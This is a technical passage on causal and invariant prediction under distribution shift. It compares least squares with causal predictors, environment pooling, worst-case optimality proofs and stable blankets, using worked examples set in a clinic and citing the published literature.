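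Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, give an example in which the intervention changes only the averages. The label has variance 0.2 and no observed causes, so the causal predictor always predicts the mean and has an error of 0.2. Three features are downstream of the label. Least squares gives two of them a weight of 0.4 each, which reduces the error to 0.04. The intervention then changes the average noise in the features from 1 to −1. Every least squares prediction falls by 1.6, and the error rises to 0.04 + 1.6² = 2.6. In another of their examples, the intervention acts on the label, which the model here excludes. Least squares then has the smaller error, 0.2 against 1.2 for the causal predictor, because it uses effects of the label, which shift when the label does.

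### Failure without a change in X2's equation

If the variance of the label's noise in the effect example falls from 10 to 0.1, while a stays at 1 and the equation for X2 stays the same, the least-squares rule has an error of 0.1/121 + 100/121 ≈ 0.83, against 0.1 for the causal predictor. Relying on X2 made sense when the label's noise had ten times the variance of the noise in X2. Now that the label's noise has only a tenth of that variance, the rule adds the noise in X2 to predictions that X1 could have made almost perfectly.

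This is a weaker kind of failure than the earlier ones. Least squares has eight times the error of the causal predictor here, but its error can exceed the causal predictor's by at most 0.83 when only the label's noise changes. Over all noise variances from 0 to 10, the worst-case risk is 0.91 for least squares and 10 for the causal predictor. Worst-case risk is therefore a reason to prefer the causal predictor only when there are interventions on X2, not when the label's noise alone varies.

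A user who tracked the error of least squares could easily miss this failure, because that error has fallen from 0.91 to 0.83. The failure can be just as easy to miss in the confounder example. If a drug stops the infection from affecting the disease, so that Y := X1 + ε, the least-squares error is ε − H/2 − ζ/2. Its mean square is 1.5, the same as before the drug, while the causal predictor's has dropped from 2 to 1.

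### Why more data does not help

A larger sample brings the fitted weights closer to Σ⁻¹ρ, the least-squares weights of the training distribution. In the effect example, the estimated weight on X2 is 0.91 with a standard error of about 0.009 for 1,000 observations and about 0.0009 for 100,000. The confidence interval narrows around 0.91, although the causal predictor's weight on X2 is 0. A held-out test set from the training distribution does not reveal that least squares will fail under interventions, because least squares predicts better than the causal predictor on that distribution.

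The usual guarantee from learning theory also covers only risk on the training distribution. Ahuja and colleagues restate it in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* for a finite set of candidate rules and a bounded loss. With enough data, the chosen rule's risk is within ν of the best candidate's, and halving ν takes about four times as much data.

They also ran an experiment with images of digits that shows the limit outside linear regression. The label recorded whether the digit was 5 or more, and random noise flipped a quarter of the labels. In one version, the digit's colour indicated whether the noise had flipped the label, so it carried information about the label's noise, as X2 does here. This indication was right 80 to 90 per cent of the time in training but wrong 90 per cent of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training had a test error of about 0.7, worse than guessing,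 and did poorly with every training set size from 1,000 to 60,000 images.

### Why pooling environments does not help much

Data from several environments can reveal that the weight on X2 is unstable, because the weight may differ between them. Pooling the data discards this information. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the routine practice of shuffling data has the same effect, and note that data do not come shuffled in nature. For example, the original NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be similar.

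Let environments A and B have covariance matrices Σ_A and Σ_B and least-squares weights w_A and w_B, and let a share π of the pooled data come from A. With all means zero, the pooled weights are

w = [πΣ_A + (1 − π)Σ_B]⁻¹ [πΣ_A w_A + (1 − π)Σ_B w_B].

This is an average of w_A and w_B in which the environment with more variable features counts for more. Arjovsky and colleagues' two environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, with a = 1 in both. Least squares gives X2 a weight of 0.91 in the first, 0.95 in the second, and 0.94 in an equal mixture. The difference between the first two weights shows that the relation is unstable, but pooling the environments still leaves a large weight on X2.

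In a small simulation with one cause and one effect, Ahuja and colleagues pooled two environments in which the label's noise had standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. Least squares gave the cause a weight of 0.34 and the effect a weight of 0.67, while the ideal weights were 1 and 0. The average noise variance is 2.02, so if the effect depended on the label with a weight of 1, the closed form gives 2.02/3.02 = 0.67 for the effect and 0.33 for the cause, close to the fitted weights.

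Pooling can succeed if the correlations with X2 cancel across environments. In the effect example with a = 1 in one environment and a = −1 in the other, least squares fitted to each environment separately gives X1 a weight of 0.09. In an equal mixture of the two, X2 is uncorrelated with both X1 and Y, so the pooled fit is exactly the causal predictor, with weight 1 on X1 and 0 on X2. The pooled weight on X1 can be larger than 0.09 because pooling takes a matrix-weighted average of the environments' weights, which can lie outside their range.

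At the causal predictor, the derivative of the pooled risk is −2 times the average of Cov(X, U) over the environments, weighted by their shares. Pooled least squares therefore recovers the causal predictor only if this average is zero. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if Cov(X, U) is non-zero in at least one environment, pooled least squares misses the causal predictor for almost all choices of the shares, even with infinite data. "Almost all" means that shares drawn at random would have probability zero of recovering it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error. With shares of 60 and 40 per cent in the example just given, the weights are 0.98 and 0.10, which is far better than 0.09 and 0.91. So pooling many environments may help if the link between label and effect varies around zero. But the covariances can't cancel if the link has the same sign everywhere, which is the more natural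 case for a disease and its symptom.

### Why training on the worst environment amounts to reweighting

Since the aim is a small worst-case risk, an obvious idea is to minimize the largest risk among the training environments instead of the average. Arjovsky and colleagues allow a baseline r_e for each environment, so that a very noisy one need not dominate, and consider the rule that minimizes

max over e of [R_e(w) − r_e].

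Their Proposition 2 shows that this is least squares on a reweighted mixture. The proof introduces a number M and rewrites the problem as minimizing M subject to R_e(w) − r_e ≤ M for every training environment. Attach a multiplier λ_e ≥ 0 to each constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives Σλ_e = 1, and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

Σ λ_e ∇R_e(w) = 0.

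That is the condition for minimizing the weighted average Σλ_eR_e(w). With squared loss and a linear rule, each R_e is convex, so the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. The multipliers are zero for environments whose constraint is slack, so all the weight goes to the worst environments. The baselines affect which environments are worst, but the solution still minimizes a weighted average of the R_e.

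With σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 and no baselines, the noisier environment gets all the weight. The rule fitted to it alone has an error of 0.95 there and 0.93 in the other environment, so no compromise between the two is necessary. Its coefficient on X2 is 0.95, slightly higher than the 0.94 from pooling. This weighting was meant to be cautious, but it moves the rule further from the causal predictor because X2 is more useful in the environment with the noisier label.

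The method does limit the error in environments that lie between the training environments. For a fixed rule, the risk in a mixture of environments is an average of their risks, so it cannot exceed the largest one. The same bound holds in the effect example for values of a between two training values, because the risk is a convex function of a. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore describe this kind of training as good for interpolation. The method has no guarantee outside the training range, and the error still grows with c² when X2 is set to c.

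They go on to say that neither pooling nor worst-environment training would ever find the invariant rule. This is true of their two environments, but it does not follow from the proposition, since some reweightings do lead to the causal predictor. Suppose the training environments of the effect example have a = 1 and a = 0. Where a = 0, X2 is pure noise, and the lowest error of any linear rule is 10, which only the weights 1 and 0 achieve. Those weights also give an error of 10 where a = 1, so they minimize the larger of the two errors. Worst-environment training therefore finds the causal predictor exactly, whereas an equal pool still puts a weight of 0.59 on X2. The outcome depends on whether the training data include an environment in which the effect-like features carry no information beyond the causes. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the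 causal features give the best worst-case predictor, assuming that such an environment exists among all the possible ones, though not necessarily in training. Methods that compare the environments with one another are meant to find the invariant rule without such an environment in training.

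## Proving when the causal features alone are the best choice

The causal predictor (γ, 0) had a larger training error than least squares in both running examples, so the argument for using it depends on its worst-case risk. Two short proofs show that no other predictor has a smaller worst-case risk. The first assumes that interventions can set X2 to any value. The second assumes only that there is one environment in which X2 is uninformative, but it restricts how the label's noise may vary.

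### When interventions can set X2 to any value

Take any linear rule with weights w1 and w2, and an environment in which an intervention sets X2 := c. The label's equation stays as it was, so Y = γᵀX1 + U and the error is

(γ − w1)ᵀX1 + U − w2ᵀc.

X1 and U are independent with mean zero. Writing Σ1 for the covariance matrix of X1, the risk is therefore

(γ − w1)ᵀΣ1(γ − w1) + Var(U) + (w2ᵀc)².

If w2 is not zero, setting c = t·w2 makes the last term t²(w2ᵀw2)², which grows without limit as t grows. Any nonzero weight on X2 therefore makes the worst-case risk infinite. In one of Arjovsky and colleagues' example environments, X2 := 10⁶, so a weight of 0.01 on X2 adds 10⁸ to the mean squared error. Adding an intercept doesn't help, because one constant cannot cancel w2ᵀc for every c.

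That leaves the rules with w2 = 0. Nothing that happens to X2 affects them, and their risk in every environment is

(γ − w1)ᵀΣ1(γ − w1) + Var(U).

The first term is never negative, and it is zero at w1 = γ. The causal predictor therefore has the smallest risk of all these rules in each environment, so it also has the smallest worst-case risk, which is the largest Var(U) across environments.

If Var(U) has no upper limit, every rule has infinite worst-case risk, so worst-case risk can't be used to choose between them. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that subtracting a baseline from the risk in each environment would remove the need for a limit.

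The causal predictor is the only best rule if Σ1 is invertible in the environment with the largest Var(U). This can fail when Σ1 is not invertible there, for example if the noisiest environment were a town where every patient smoked exactly the average amount. A slightly wrong weight on smoking would not increase the error in that town, and in the other towns the lower noise could make up for it, so a rule with that weight would tie with the causal predictor.

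"Any value" has to mean any value for each effect-like feature separately. Suppose the only intervention in the clinic is a recording fault that adds the same amount δ to the cough and the marker. Then δ cancels in the difference between the two readings. A rule with weights of 2/3 on smoking, 1/3 on cough and −1/3 on the marker therefore has a risk of 1.67 for every δ, which is lower than the causal predictor's risk of 2.

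### When X2 is uninformative in one environment

Unlimited interventions are a lot to assume about a cough score with a top and a bottom. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja and colleagues manage without them. Let Z stand for the causal features, or for whatever function of the recorded features recovers them. Ahuja and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The mean of Y given Z = z is the same function m(z) in every environment, and the variance of Y given Z = z is a constant ξ².
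- In at least one environment q, the label is independent of all the recorded features once Z is known.

By the first assumption, the predictor m(Z) has risk ξ² everywhere. Now take any other predictor f(X), linear or not, and expand its risk in environment q:

R_q(f) = E_q[(Y − m(Z))²] + E_q[(m(Z) − f(X))²] + 2E_q[(Y − m(Z))(m(Z) − f(X))].

The first term is ξ². The last term is zero, because in q the average of Y − m(Z) is zero at every value of X. Hence

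R_q(f) = ξ² + E_q[(m(Z) − f(X))²] ≥ ξ².

The worst-case risk of f is at least its risk in q, which is at least ξ². The worst-case risk of m(Z) is exactly ξ². In the two-equation model, m(Z) is γᵀX1 and ξ² is Var(U). Environment q could be a town where a drug suppresses all coughing and the marker test returns pure noise.

This proof has two advantages over the one with unlimited interventions. First, it covers mild changes. If the weight a in the effect example ranges only from 0 to 1, no rule has a worst-case risk below the causal predictor's 10, because a = 0 is in the range. Second, it covers nonlinear predictors. In the confounder example, one such rule adds X2/2 to X1 but limits the added amount to between −1 and 1. Setting X2 to a very large value raises this rule's risk only to 3, so the argument from infinite risk doesn't exclude it. The one-environment proof does exclude it, because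 setting X2 to any constant leaves the rule with a risk of at least 2.

However, the advantage of using the causal features alone can be tiny. In the effect example with a between 0 and 1, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give a worst-case risk of 10.001. With unlimited interventions, the same weights would have infinite worst-case risk.

The assumption of constant variance is also essential. Suppose that the effect example has only two environments, the training one and one in which a = 0 and the label's noise has variance 1 instead of 10. X2 is uninformative in the second environment, but the label is easier to predict there, so a predictor can give X2 some weight and still have a low risk. The causal predictor's worst-case risk is 10, from the training environment, while weights of 0.55 on X1 and 0.45 on X2 give a risk of 3.2 in both.

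The proof still holds if the residual variance changes between environments, as long as no environment has a larger one than q. The causal predictor's worst-case risk is then its risk in q, where no rule has lower risk. The environments of Arjovsky and colleagues satisfy this condition because the noise variance and the equation for X2 can change separately, so one environment combines the noisiest label with a useless X2.

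### Published versions of the claim

Bing and colleagues summarize two statements of this result from 2018. Rojas-Carulla and co-authors established that the causal predictor is a solution when an adversary chooses the set of distributions. Meinshausen stated that it is the only solution if the causal function is linear and the set contains interventions of any strength on all variables except the label.

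Bing and colleagues extend Meinshausen's statement to nonlinear functions. If a predictor f differs from the causal function, it differs at some point **a**. Under an intervention that sets every feature to its value at **a**, the label is the causal function's value plus noise, and the risk of f is the noise variance plus the squared difference between the two functions at **a**. The causal function's risk is just the noise variance, so f has a larger worst-case risk. Their model has no effects of the label or hidden confounders, but the argument would still hold with both, because setting all the features at once removes every arrow into them.

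In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues make the broader claim that, over all the interventions they allow, a predictor is invariant exactly when it has the best worst-case risk, and exactly when it uses only the label's direct causes. Ahuja and colleagues note that the paper did not give a proof linking the causal predictor to the best worst-case risk.

In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) proves two results for the case where the graph and the label's equation stay fixed. The first is that an invariant predictor must depend only on the label's parents. In an environment that fixes all features at a point x, an invariant predictor must give the average label, which depends only on the values of the parents. The second is that this causal predictor has the smallest possible worst-case risk. Arjovsky fixes all features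 at the point where the causal predictor has its largest error. Because the features are now constant, no rule can do better than the average label, which is what the causal predictor gives. No rule can therefore have a smaller worst-case risk.

The step from worst-case risk back to invariance is weaker than the paper claims. In the thesis, the condition at this step includes both invariance and the best worst-case risk, so invariance follows by definition. The best worst-case risk alone does not imply invariance. Suppose the noise in severity has variance 4 among non-smokers and 1 among smokers. A rule that overstates every smoker's severity by one unit has a mean squared error of 2 for smokers and 4 for non-smokers. Over all possible mixtures of patients, its worst-case risk is 4, the same as the causal predictor's, even though the rule is wrong about smokers.

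Arjovsky adds that the equivalence holds only if the set contains every intervention that does not affect the label. A smaller set leaves more invariant predictors, for example when no intervention disturbs some of the label's effects. His model also has no hidden variables. In *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja and colleagues cite *Invariant Risk Minimization* for the statement that (γ, 0) is ideal in the two-equation model. The equivalence does not directly cover that model, because it has hidden confounders, but the two proofs above do.

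Christiansen and colleagues allow hidden variables to affect every feature. Their label is Y := f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ combines the hidden causes with noise. Interventions on the features leave the distribution of ξ alone, so the causal function has risk Var(ξ) in every environment. Another predictor g has risk

E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

Only the last term can be negative, so g can beat the causal function only by exploiting a correlation between the features and ξ. If at least one intervention makes the features independent of the hidden variables, the last term is zero in that environment, and the causal function has the best worst-case risk (their Proposition 3.1). The proof resembles that of Ahuja and colleagues but does not assume that the mean label given the causes is invariant.

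Their Proposition 3.3 bounds how far a better predictor can be from the causal function when no such intervention exists. Let D² be the mean squared difference between the predictions of g and f in some environment, and let S² = Var(ξ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the risk of g is at least

D² + S² − 2DS.

If the worst-case risk of g is no larger than S², then D² ≤ 2DS, so D² ≤ 4S². In the effect example, S² = 10, so any rule that matches or beats the causal predictor has predictions that differ from the causal predictor's by at most about 6.3 units in root mean square. The factor of 4 cannot be lowered in general. If the features revealed ξ, the rule f(X) + 2ξ would have an error of −ξ. Its risk would therefore equal the causal predictor's, and D² would be exactly 4S².

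For linear rules, the bound on predictions also limits the weights. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ], which is the smallest mean square of any combination of features whose weights have length 1. If b and b̄ are the weights of the causal function and the other rule, then D² ≥ λ‖b − b̄‖², and therefore

‖b − b̄‖² ≤ 4S²/λ.

If S² = 10 and some environment has λ = 4,000, the two weight vectors differ by at most 0.1. If λ can grow without limit, they must be equal (Proposition 3.2). Random shifts of unlimited variance in every direction satisfy this condition, but the common shift of cough and marker does not.

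Proposition 3.4 covers the case where the assumed set of interventions is wrong. If the actual set is smaller, the best rule for the assumed set still has a worst-case risk no larger than the causal function's, but its risk can be much larger under interventions outside the assumed set. Christiansen and colleagues give an example in which shifts of a single feature are assumed to lie between 0 and K. If the feature and ξ have positive covariance, the best slope differs from the causal one, and its error grows without limit as shifts increase beyond K. A user who chooses a non-causal rule because interventions are limited in size therefore needs to be right about the limit.

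| Result | Environments required | Can a hidden variable affect both X1 and the label? | Is the causal predictor the only best one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues, Proposition 1 | one in which the other features add nothing | no | not shown |
| Bing and colleagues, Lemma 1 | all features set jointly, to every possible value | not in their model | yes |
| Arjovsky, thesis | all interventions that leave the label's equation alone | not in his model | only if invariance is also required |
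| Christiansen and colleagues, Proposition 3.1 | one in which the features are independent of the hidden variables | yes | not shown |
| Christiansen and colleagues, Proposition 3.2 | feature variation without limit in every direction (linear rules) | yes | yes |

### When the confounder also affects the causal features

The two-equation model assumes that X1 is independent of H. Suppose instead that unrecorded hardship both makes people smoke more and worsens their lungs:

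X1 := H + ν, Y := X1 + H + ε,

where H, ν and ε are independent with variance 1, and there is no X2. The covariance of X1 and Y is 3 and the variance of X1 is 2, so least squares gives X1 a weight of 1.5, although its causal weight is 1. Least squares uses smoking partly as a cause of the disease and partly as a sign of hardship.

When an intervention assigns smoking at random, with variance s², smoking no longer predicts hardship, so the extra half unit of weight on smoking only adds error.

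| Weight on X1 | Error in training | Error after X1 is randomized |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (least squares) | 1.5 | 2 + 0.25s² |
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 2 |

With confounding, the proof that uses unlimited interventions on X2 fails at its second step. The risk of a rule with weight w on X1 then has an extra term, 2(1 − w)Cov(X1, U), which is negative when w is above 1. The causal weight therefore does not give the lowest training risk, even among rules that use only the causal feature.

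The one-environment proof of Ahuja and colleagues fails too, because the mean of Y given its observed parents is no longer invariant. If the variables are Gaussian,

E[Y | X1 = x] = x + E[H | X1 = x] = x + x/(1 + Var(ν)).

The slope is 1.5 in training, 1.25 if Var(ν) rises to 3, and 1 after randomization. The label's equation is the same in all three cases, and E[Y | X1, H] = X1 + H is invariant, but H is unobserved. A method that selects features with a stable regression would therefore reject smoking, even though smoking is a cause of the label.

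Proposition 3.1 of Christiansen and colleagues still applies. They call an intervention *confounding-removing* if it makes the features independent of the hidden variables, as randomization does here. If the set of environments contains the randomized one with s² > 0, any weight w other than 1 has a worst-case risk of at least 2 + s²(1 − w)², so the causal weight is best. But the gain may be too small to justify the higher training error. With s² = 0.01, the causal weight lowers the worst-case risk from 2.0025 to 2 and raises the training error from 1.5 to 2. It is still the best choice under the worst-case criterion, which doesn't account for how common each environment is.

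A shift such as X1 := H + ν + δ keeps the link between X1 and H, and Christiansen and colleagues class it as confounding-preserving. The least-squares rule then has an error of 1.5 + 0.25δ², which is below the causal predictor's 2 when |δ| is less than about 1.4. If δ can be arbitrarily large, the causal weight is again the only best choice.

When the model also includes effect-like features, a single environment has to cut all the links together. Suppose the example also has X2 := Y + ζ, where ζ has variance 1. One environment randomizes X1 with variance 1 and leaves X2 alone, while another sets X2 to zero and leaves X1 confounded. Each environment cuts one link, but weights of 1.2 on X1 and 0.2 on X2 give errors of 1.48 and 1.68, both below the causal predictor's 2. If interventions could set X2 to any value, the weight on X2 would have to be zero, and the environment that randomizes X1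 would then force the weight on X1 to be 1.

None of these results gives the value of γ. With one Gaussian feature, the confounded model has the same joint distribution as an unconfounded model with Y := 1.5X1 + ε′, where ε′ has variance 1.5. We therefore cannot distinguish the two models with any amount of data from the training distribution, even though the causal weight is 1 in the confounded model and 1.5 in the unconfounded one. An instrument would identify γ. For example, if the price of cigarettes changes smoking and is otherwise unrelated to the disease and to hardship, γ is the covariance of price with severity divided by the covariance of price with smoking.

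Christiansen and colleagues also describe an intervention that changes how the feature depends on the confounder, setting X1 := kH for some positive k. H can then be computed exactly from the feature, so a weight above the causal one predicts better. How far above depends on the scale of H, which the training data can't determine because every scale gives the same training distribution in their example. The causal weight's error is 2 at every scale, while the error of any other weight has no upper bound across scales.

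### A checklist for using the claim

Before relying on the claim that (γ, 0) has the best worst-case risk, check the following.

1. No intervention changes γ, or shifts the mean of the label's noise or of a hidden confounder.
2. X1 contains no effects of the label.
3. Var(U) has a finite upper limit over the set of environments.
4. Either interventions can set each effect-like feature to any value independently of the others, or X2 is uninformative in an environment where Var(U) is at its largest.
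5. X1 is independent of the hidden confounders. If it is not, some environment with the largest Var(U) must make X1 and X2 together independent of U, or the features must be open to unlimited shifts in every direction.
6. The data allow an estimate of γ. If X1 is confounded, regressing the label on X1 does not provide one.
7. The largest error matters more than the average one. For a clinic that expects only small changes in how its patients cough, least squares may be the better choice.

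## Keeping effects that no intervention disturbs

The proofs in favour of the causal predictor assume that some environment makes every effect-like feature useless, or that interventions can set each one to any value. A clinic may know that neither is true. Suppose the effect example has a second effect, such as a score that a machine computes from a lung scan:

X3 := Y + ζ₃, where ζ₃ has variance 1,

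and suppose nothing ever changes this equation. Regressing the label on X1 and X3 gives weights of 1/11 and 10/11. The prediction error is then ε/11 − 10ζ₃/11, with a mean square of 0.91. Neither X1 nor X2 appears in it, so no intervention on them can change it.

| Features used | Error in training | Error if X2 := 0 | Error if X2 := 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| X1 and X3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
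| X1, X2 and X3 | 0.48 | 5.2 | 27.9 |

Using the causal feature alone therefore makes the error eleven times as large without adding any protection against interventions. Adding X2 as well lowers the training error slightly but makes the predictor vulnerable to interventions again.

Keeping X3 requires the label's noise to stay the same. If the noise became much smaller, the causal predictor would do better, as in the earlier comparison with X2. Unless stated otherwise, the results below on safe effects assume no interventions on the label, including changes to its noise.

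### Finding the stable blanket on a graph

Niklas Pfister and co-authors named the set of features worth keeping the stable blanket in 2021. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, describe it as a refinement of the Markov blanket, which consists of the label's parents, its children and the children's other parents. The Markov blanket contains everything useful for prediction in a single environment. To get the stable blanket:

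1. Mark each child of the label on which some permitted intervention acts directly.
2. Remove the marked children and all their descendants.
3. Keep the label's parents, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children.

The graph below has the same arrows as the running example in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026), with variable names from the clinic.

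| Feature | Its causes | Do interventions act on it? | In the stable blanket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | none | no | yes, a parent of severity |
| Smoking | age | yes | yes, a parent of severity |
| Scan | severity | no | yes, a safe effect |
| Cough | severity, age | yes | no, a disturbed effect |
| Lost sleep | cough | no | no, a descendant of the cough |

The predictor can still use smoking, because interventions on smoking don't change how severity depends on its causes. It leaves out lost sleep, even though nobody intervenes on sleep directly, because a cough suppressant changes that too. Among patients who sleep equally well, those taking the suppressant are sicker on average, so the relation between sleep and severity depends on the environment.

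A safe effect's parents other than the disease also matter for prediction. Suppose the scan score also depends on a machine setting M with variance 1, so that X3 := Y + M + ζ₃. A rule that uses X1, X3 and M can subtract the setting, so its error stays at 0.91 even if a hospital turns the setting up. Without M the error is 1.67, and it rises further after such a change. The setting therefore belongs in the stable blanket, although it neither causes the disease nor results from it.

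### What the stable blanket guarantees

Lemma 2 of Kühne and colleagues states that, in each environment, the average label given the stable blanket has the smallest risk of any predictor, linear or not, that avoids the removed features. Once the stable blanket is known, the other permitted features carry no further information about the label, so the best prediction from all permitted features uses only the stable blanket. This prediction rule is the same in every environment. The earlier result of Pfister and co-authors covered only an average risk among invariant sets. Since the label's parents are permitted features, the lemma implies that predicting from the stable blanket never has a larger risk than predicting from the parents in the same environment.

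If people react to the predictor, different predictors may lead to different environments, so a comparison within one environment is not enough. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. A customer who wants a lower premium can install safety features, which makes a claim less likely, or choose another colour, which does not. Kühne and colleagues model this as a game in which the insurer publishes a predictor and the customers then choose an intervention.

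Their Theorem 3 shows that the stable blanket does at least as well as the parents for two kinds of customer. The first wants to make the predictor's error as large as possible, and the result follows directly from Lemma 2. The second wants a higher or lower average prediction and incurs a cost for changing features. For both predictors, the average prediction equals the average label in every environment. Each intervention is therefore worth the same to these customers under either predictor, so they choose the same intervention and Lemma 2 applies again.

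If people have other motives, a predictor that uses only the parents can have a lower error than one that uses the stable blanket. In a counterexample from the same paper, a cause X1 can be 0 or 1, and the label equals 1 with probability 1/2 when X1 = 0 and 1/3 when X1 = 1. The label can be read exactly from an undisturbed effect when X1 = 1, but that effect is always 0 when X1 = 0. The parent-based predictor has a mean squared error of 1/4 when X1 = 0 and 2/9 when X1 = 1, while the stable blanket has errors of 1/4 and 0. If people want the average square of the prediction to be small, they choose X1 = 1 for the parent-based predictor, which gives an error of 2/9, and X1 = 0 for the stable blanket, which gives 1/4.

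### The simulation with three predictors

Kühne and colleagues also simulated the game. In the clinic's names, their linear equations are:

- age := N₁
- smoking := 1.1 age + 0.3N₂ + shift
- severity := smoking + 0.8 age + 0.4N₃
- scan := 1.2 severity + 0.5N₄
- cough := 1.4 severity + 0.55 age + 0.2N₅ + shift
- lost sleep := 1.3 cough + 0.2N₆

Every N is an independent Gaussian variable with variance 1. A neural network chose the two shifts, each at most b in size, either to maximize the mean squared error or to minimize the average prediction. The predictors used the exact regression weights of the training distribution, so estimation error did not affect the results.

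The errors of the parents and the stable blanket stayed constant as b grew, with the stable blanket's lower. The predictor with all five features was the best for small b, but its error rose sharply as b grew. From the equations, the parents have an error of 0.4² = 0.16, and adding the scan reduces it to 0.083. Using all five features gives an error of 0.016 before any shift. That predictor has a weight of 0.57 on the cough, so moving every cough down by b lowers the average prediction by 0.57b and raises the error to 0.016 + 0.33b². This exceeds the stable blanket's error of 0.083 once b passes 0.45, and the parents' error of 0.16 once b passes 0.66.

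A nonlinear version with predictors learned from data gave the same ordering, but the errors of the predictors using the parents and the stable blanket rose slightly. For the parents, the rise came entirely from estimation error, because the shifts moved people to values where the fit was poor. For the stable blanket, about 80 per cent of the rise came instead from the shifts moving the label to values at which the scan was less informative. More training data flattened both error curves, but the predictor with all five features still failed.

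### When the stable blanket is worst-case optimal

Lemma 2 leaves open whether a predictor that uses the disturbed effects could have a smaller worst-case risk. By Theorem 5 of Kühne and colleagues, none can if, for each environment e, there is another environment e′ in which the stable blanket has the same distribution as in e and the removed features add nothing about the label once the permitted ones are known. The proof resembles the one-environment proof for the causal predictor. In e′, no predictor has a smaller risk than the one that uses the stable blanket, and that predictor has the same risk in e as in e′.

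Two simpler requirements together are sufficient:

- Interventions can replace all the disturbed children of the label with independent noise at once, leaving everything else as it was.
- No undisturbed child of the label is a descendant of a disturbed one.

The theorem also applies if interventions can come arbitrarily close to such an environment, for instance by adding noise of ever larger variance to the cough. If they can only weaken the link between disease and cough a little, the theorem does not apply, and a rule that uses the cough may be better.

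The second requirement can fail in ordinary medical settings. Suppose half the patients have an infection, and doctors give some patients an antibiotic according to habits that differ between hospitals. A laboratory test for the infection is always right for patients not taking the antibiotic and wrong for 10 per cent of those taking it. The antibiotic is a disturbed effect of the infection and the test is a descendant of the antibiotic, so the stable blanket is empty. A predictor based on it gives every patient a probability of 1/2, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Another predictor uses the test result itself for patients not taking the antibiotic, and for those taking it predicts 0.9 after a positive test and 0.1 after a negative one. Its mean squared error is at most 0.09 in every hospital. This counterexample is from Kühne and colleagues, with the medical setting and one choice of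 probability added here.

The same thing happens in linear models. Suppose the effect example has X4 := Y + X2 + ζ₄ in place of X3, where ζ₄ has variance 1. X4 is a descendant of the disturbed effect X2, so the stable blanket is X1 alone, with an error of 10. But X4 − X2 = Y + ζ₄ however X2 is disturbed, and weights of 1/11 on X1, 10/11 on X4 and −10/11 on X2 give an error of 0.91 in every environment. Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph that violates the second requirement has some model in which another rule beats the stable blanket in all environments. Every graph also has some model in which the stable blanket is optimal, so when the requirement is violated, the graph alone does not determine whether a better rule exists.

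Keeping such a feature is not always right. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had already studied the graph of the antibiotic example in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*. They considered predictors that treat the disturbed feature as if someone had set it by hand, and found cases where using the test gives a larger worst-case risk than ignoring it. In a similar case from Kühne and colleagues, such a predictor has an error of 0.25 in training but 0.75 in a later environment, while a constant prediction has an error of 0.67 in both. To choose which features to use, Liu and colleagues train a neural network to find the behaviour of the disturbed features that causes the largest error for each candidate set of features, then pick the set for which that error is smallest.

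### Safe features with hidden confounders

A confounded feature can also be safe to use. Suppose interventions in the original clinic disturb the cough but never the marker, the infection or the disease. Then a rule using smoking and the marker has an error of 1.5 in every environment, compared with 2 for a rule using smoking alone.

With hidden variables, however, there may be no single stable blanket. Kühne and colleagues extend their results using a construction by Hanqing Xiang, which they also need for an experiment in a light tunnel. One of their examples has a label of variance 1 and three features:

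- A := aY + noise.
- B := noise, with a mean that interventions shift.
- C := B + noise.

All the noise terms have variance 1. One hidden cause links the noise in A and B, and another links the label with the noise in C, each with a covariance of 1/2. A alone and the pair B and C each have a stable relation to the label, but all three together do not. The error is 1/(1 + a²) with A and 0.75 with B and C. A is therefore the better choice if a = 2 (error 0.2) and the worse one if a = 0.5 (error 0.8), although the graph is the same in both cases. A rule based on A and the difference C − B has a lower error than either set, because the difference cancels the shift.

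If a hidden cause such as unrecorded hardship affects both smoking and the disease, and interventions act on smoking, there may be no invariant set.

### Problems with no causal features

A doctor who diagnoses a disease from symptoms, or a program that reads a scan, may have only effects of the disease as features. The causal predictor is then a constant, the average label. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) calls this predictor vacuous. If the user knows which symptoms no intervention disturbs, the stable blanket gives a better predictor. With an image, nobody can list the undisturbed pixels, and the frequency of the disease may also change.

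Wang and Veitch (2022) analyse such a case in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*. Their example is based on a program that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand, where room lighting, worn cameras and eye drops affected the photographs. In some clinics, staff might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, which would make brightness a sign of disease there. In the model, a hidden common cause affects both the disease and these nuisance factors, and only the distribution of that cause differs between clinics. The part of the image that the nuisance factors do not affect, such as damaged blood vessels, therefore has the same distribution in every clinic among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it.

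No single predictor is best in all clinics, because the same damaged vessel is stronger evidence of disease where the disease is common. The loss is limited, though. Let r(y) be the average loss among patients with label y, for a predictor that uses only the untouched part. Then r(y) is the same everywhere, and the risk in a new clinic e′ is

R_e′ = Σ P_e′(y) r(y), summed over the values y of the label.

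If no label value becomes more than k times as common as in training, the risk grows at most k-fold. For example, suppose a program misses 20 per cent of sick patients and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy ones. If the share of patients who are sick rises from a tenth in training to three tenths, the error rate rises from 6.5 to 9.5 per cent. Here k is 3, so the bound is 19.5 per cent.

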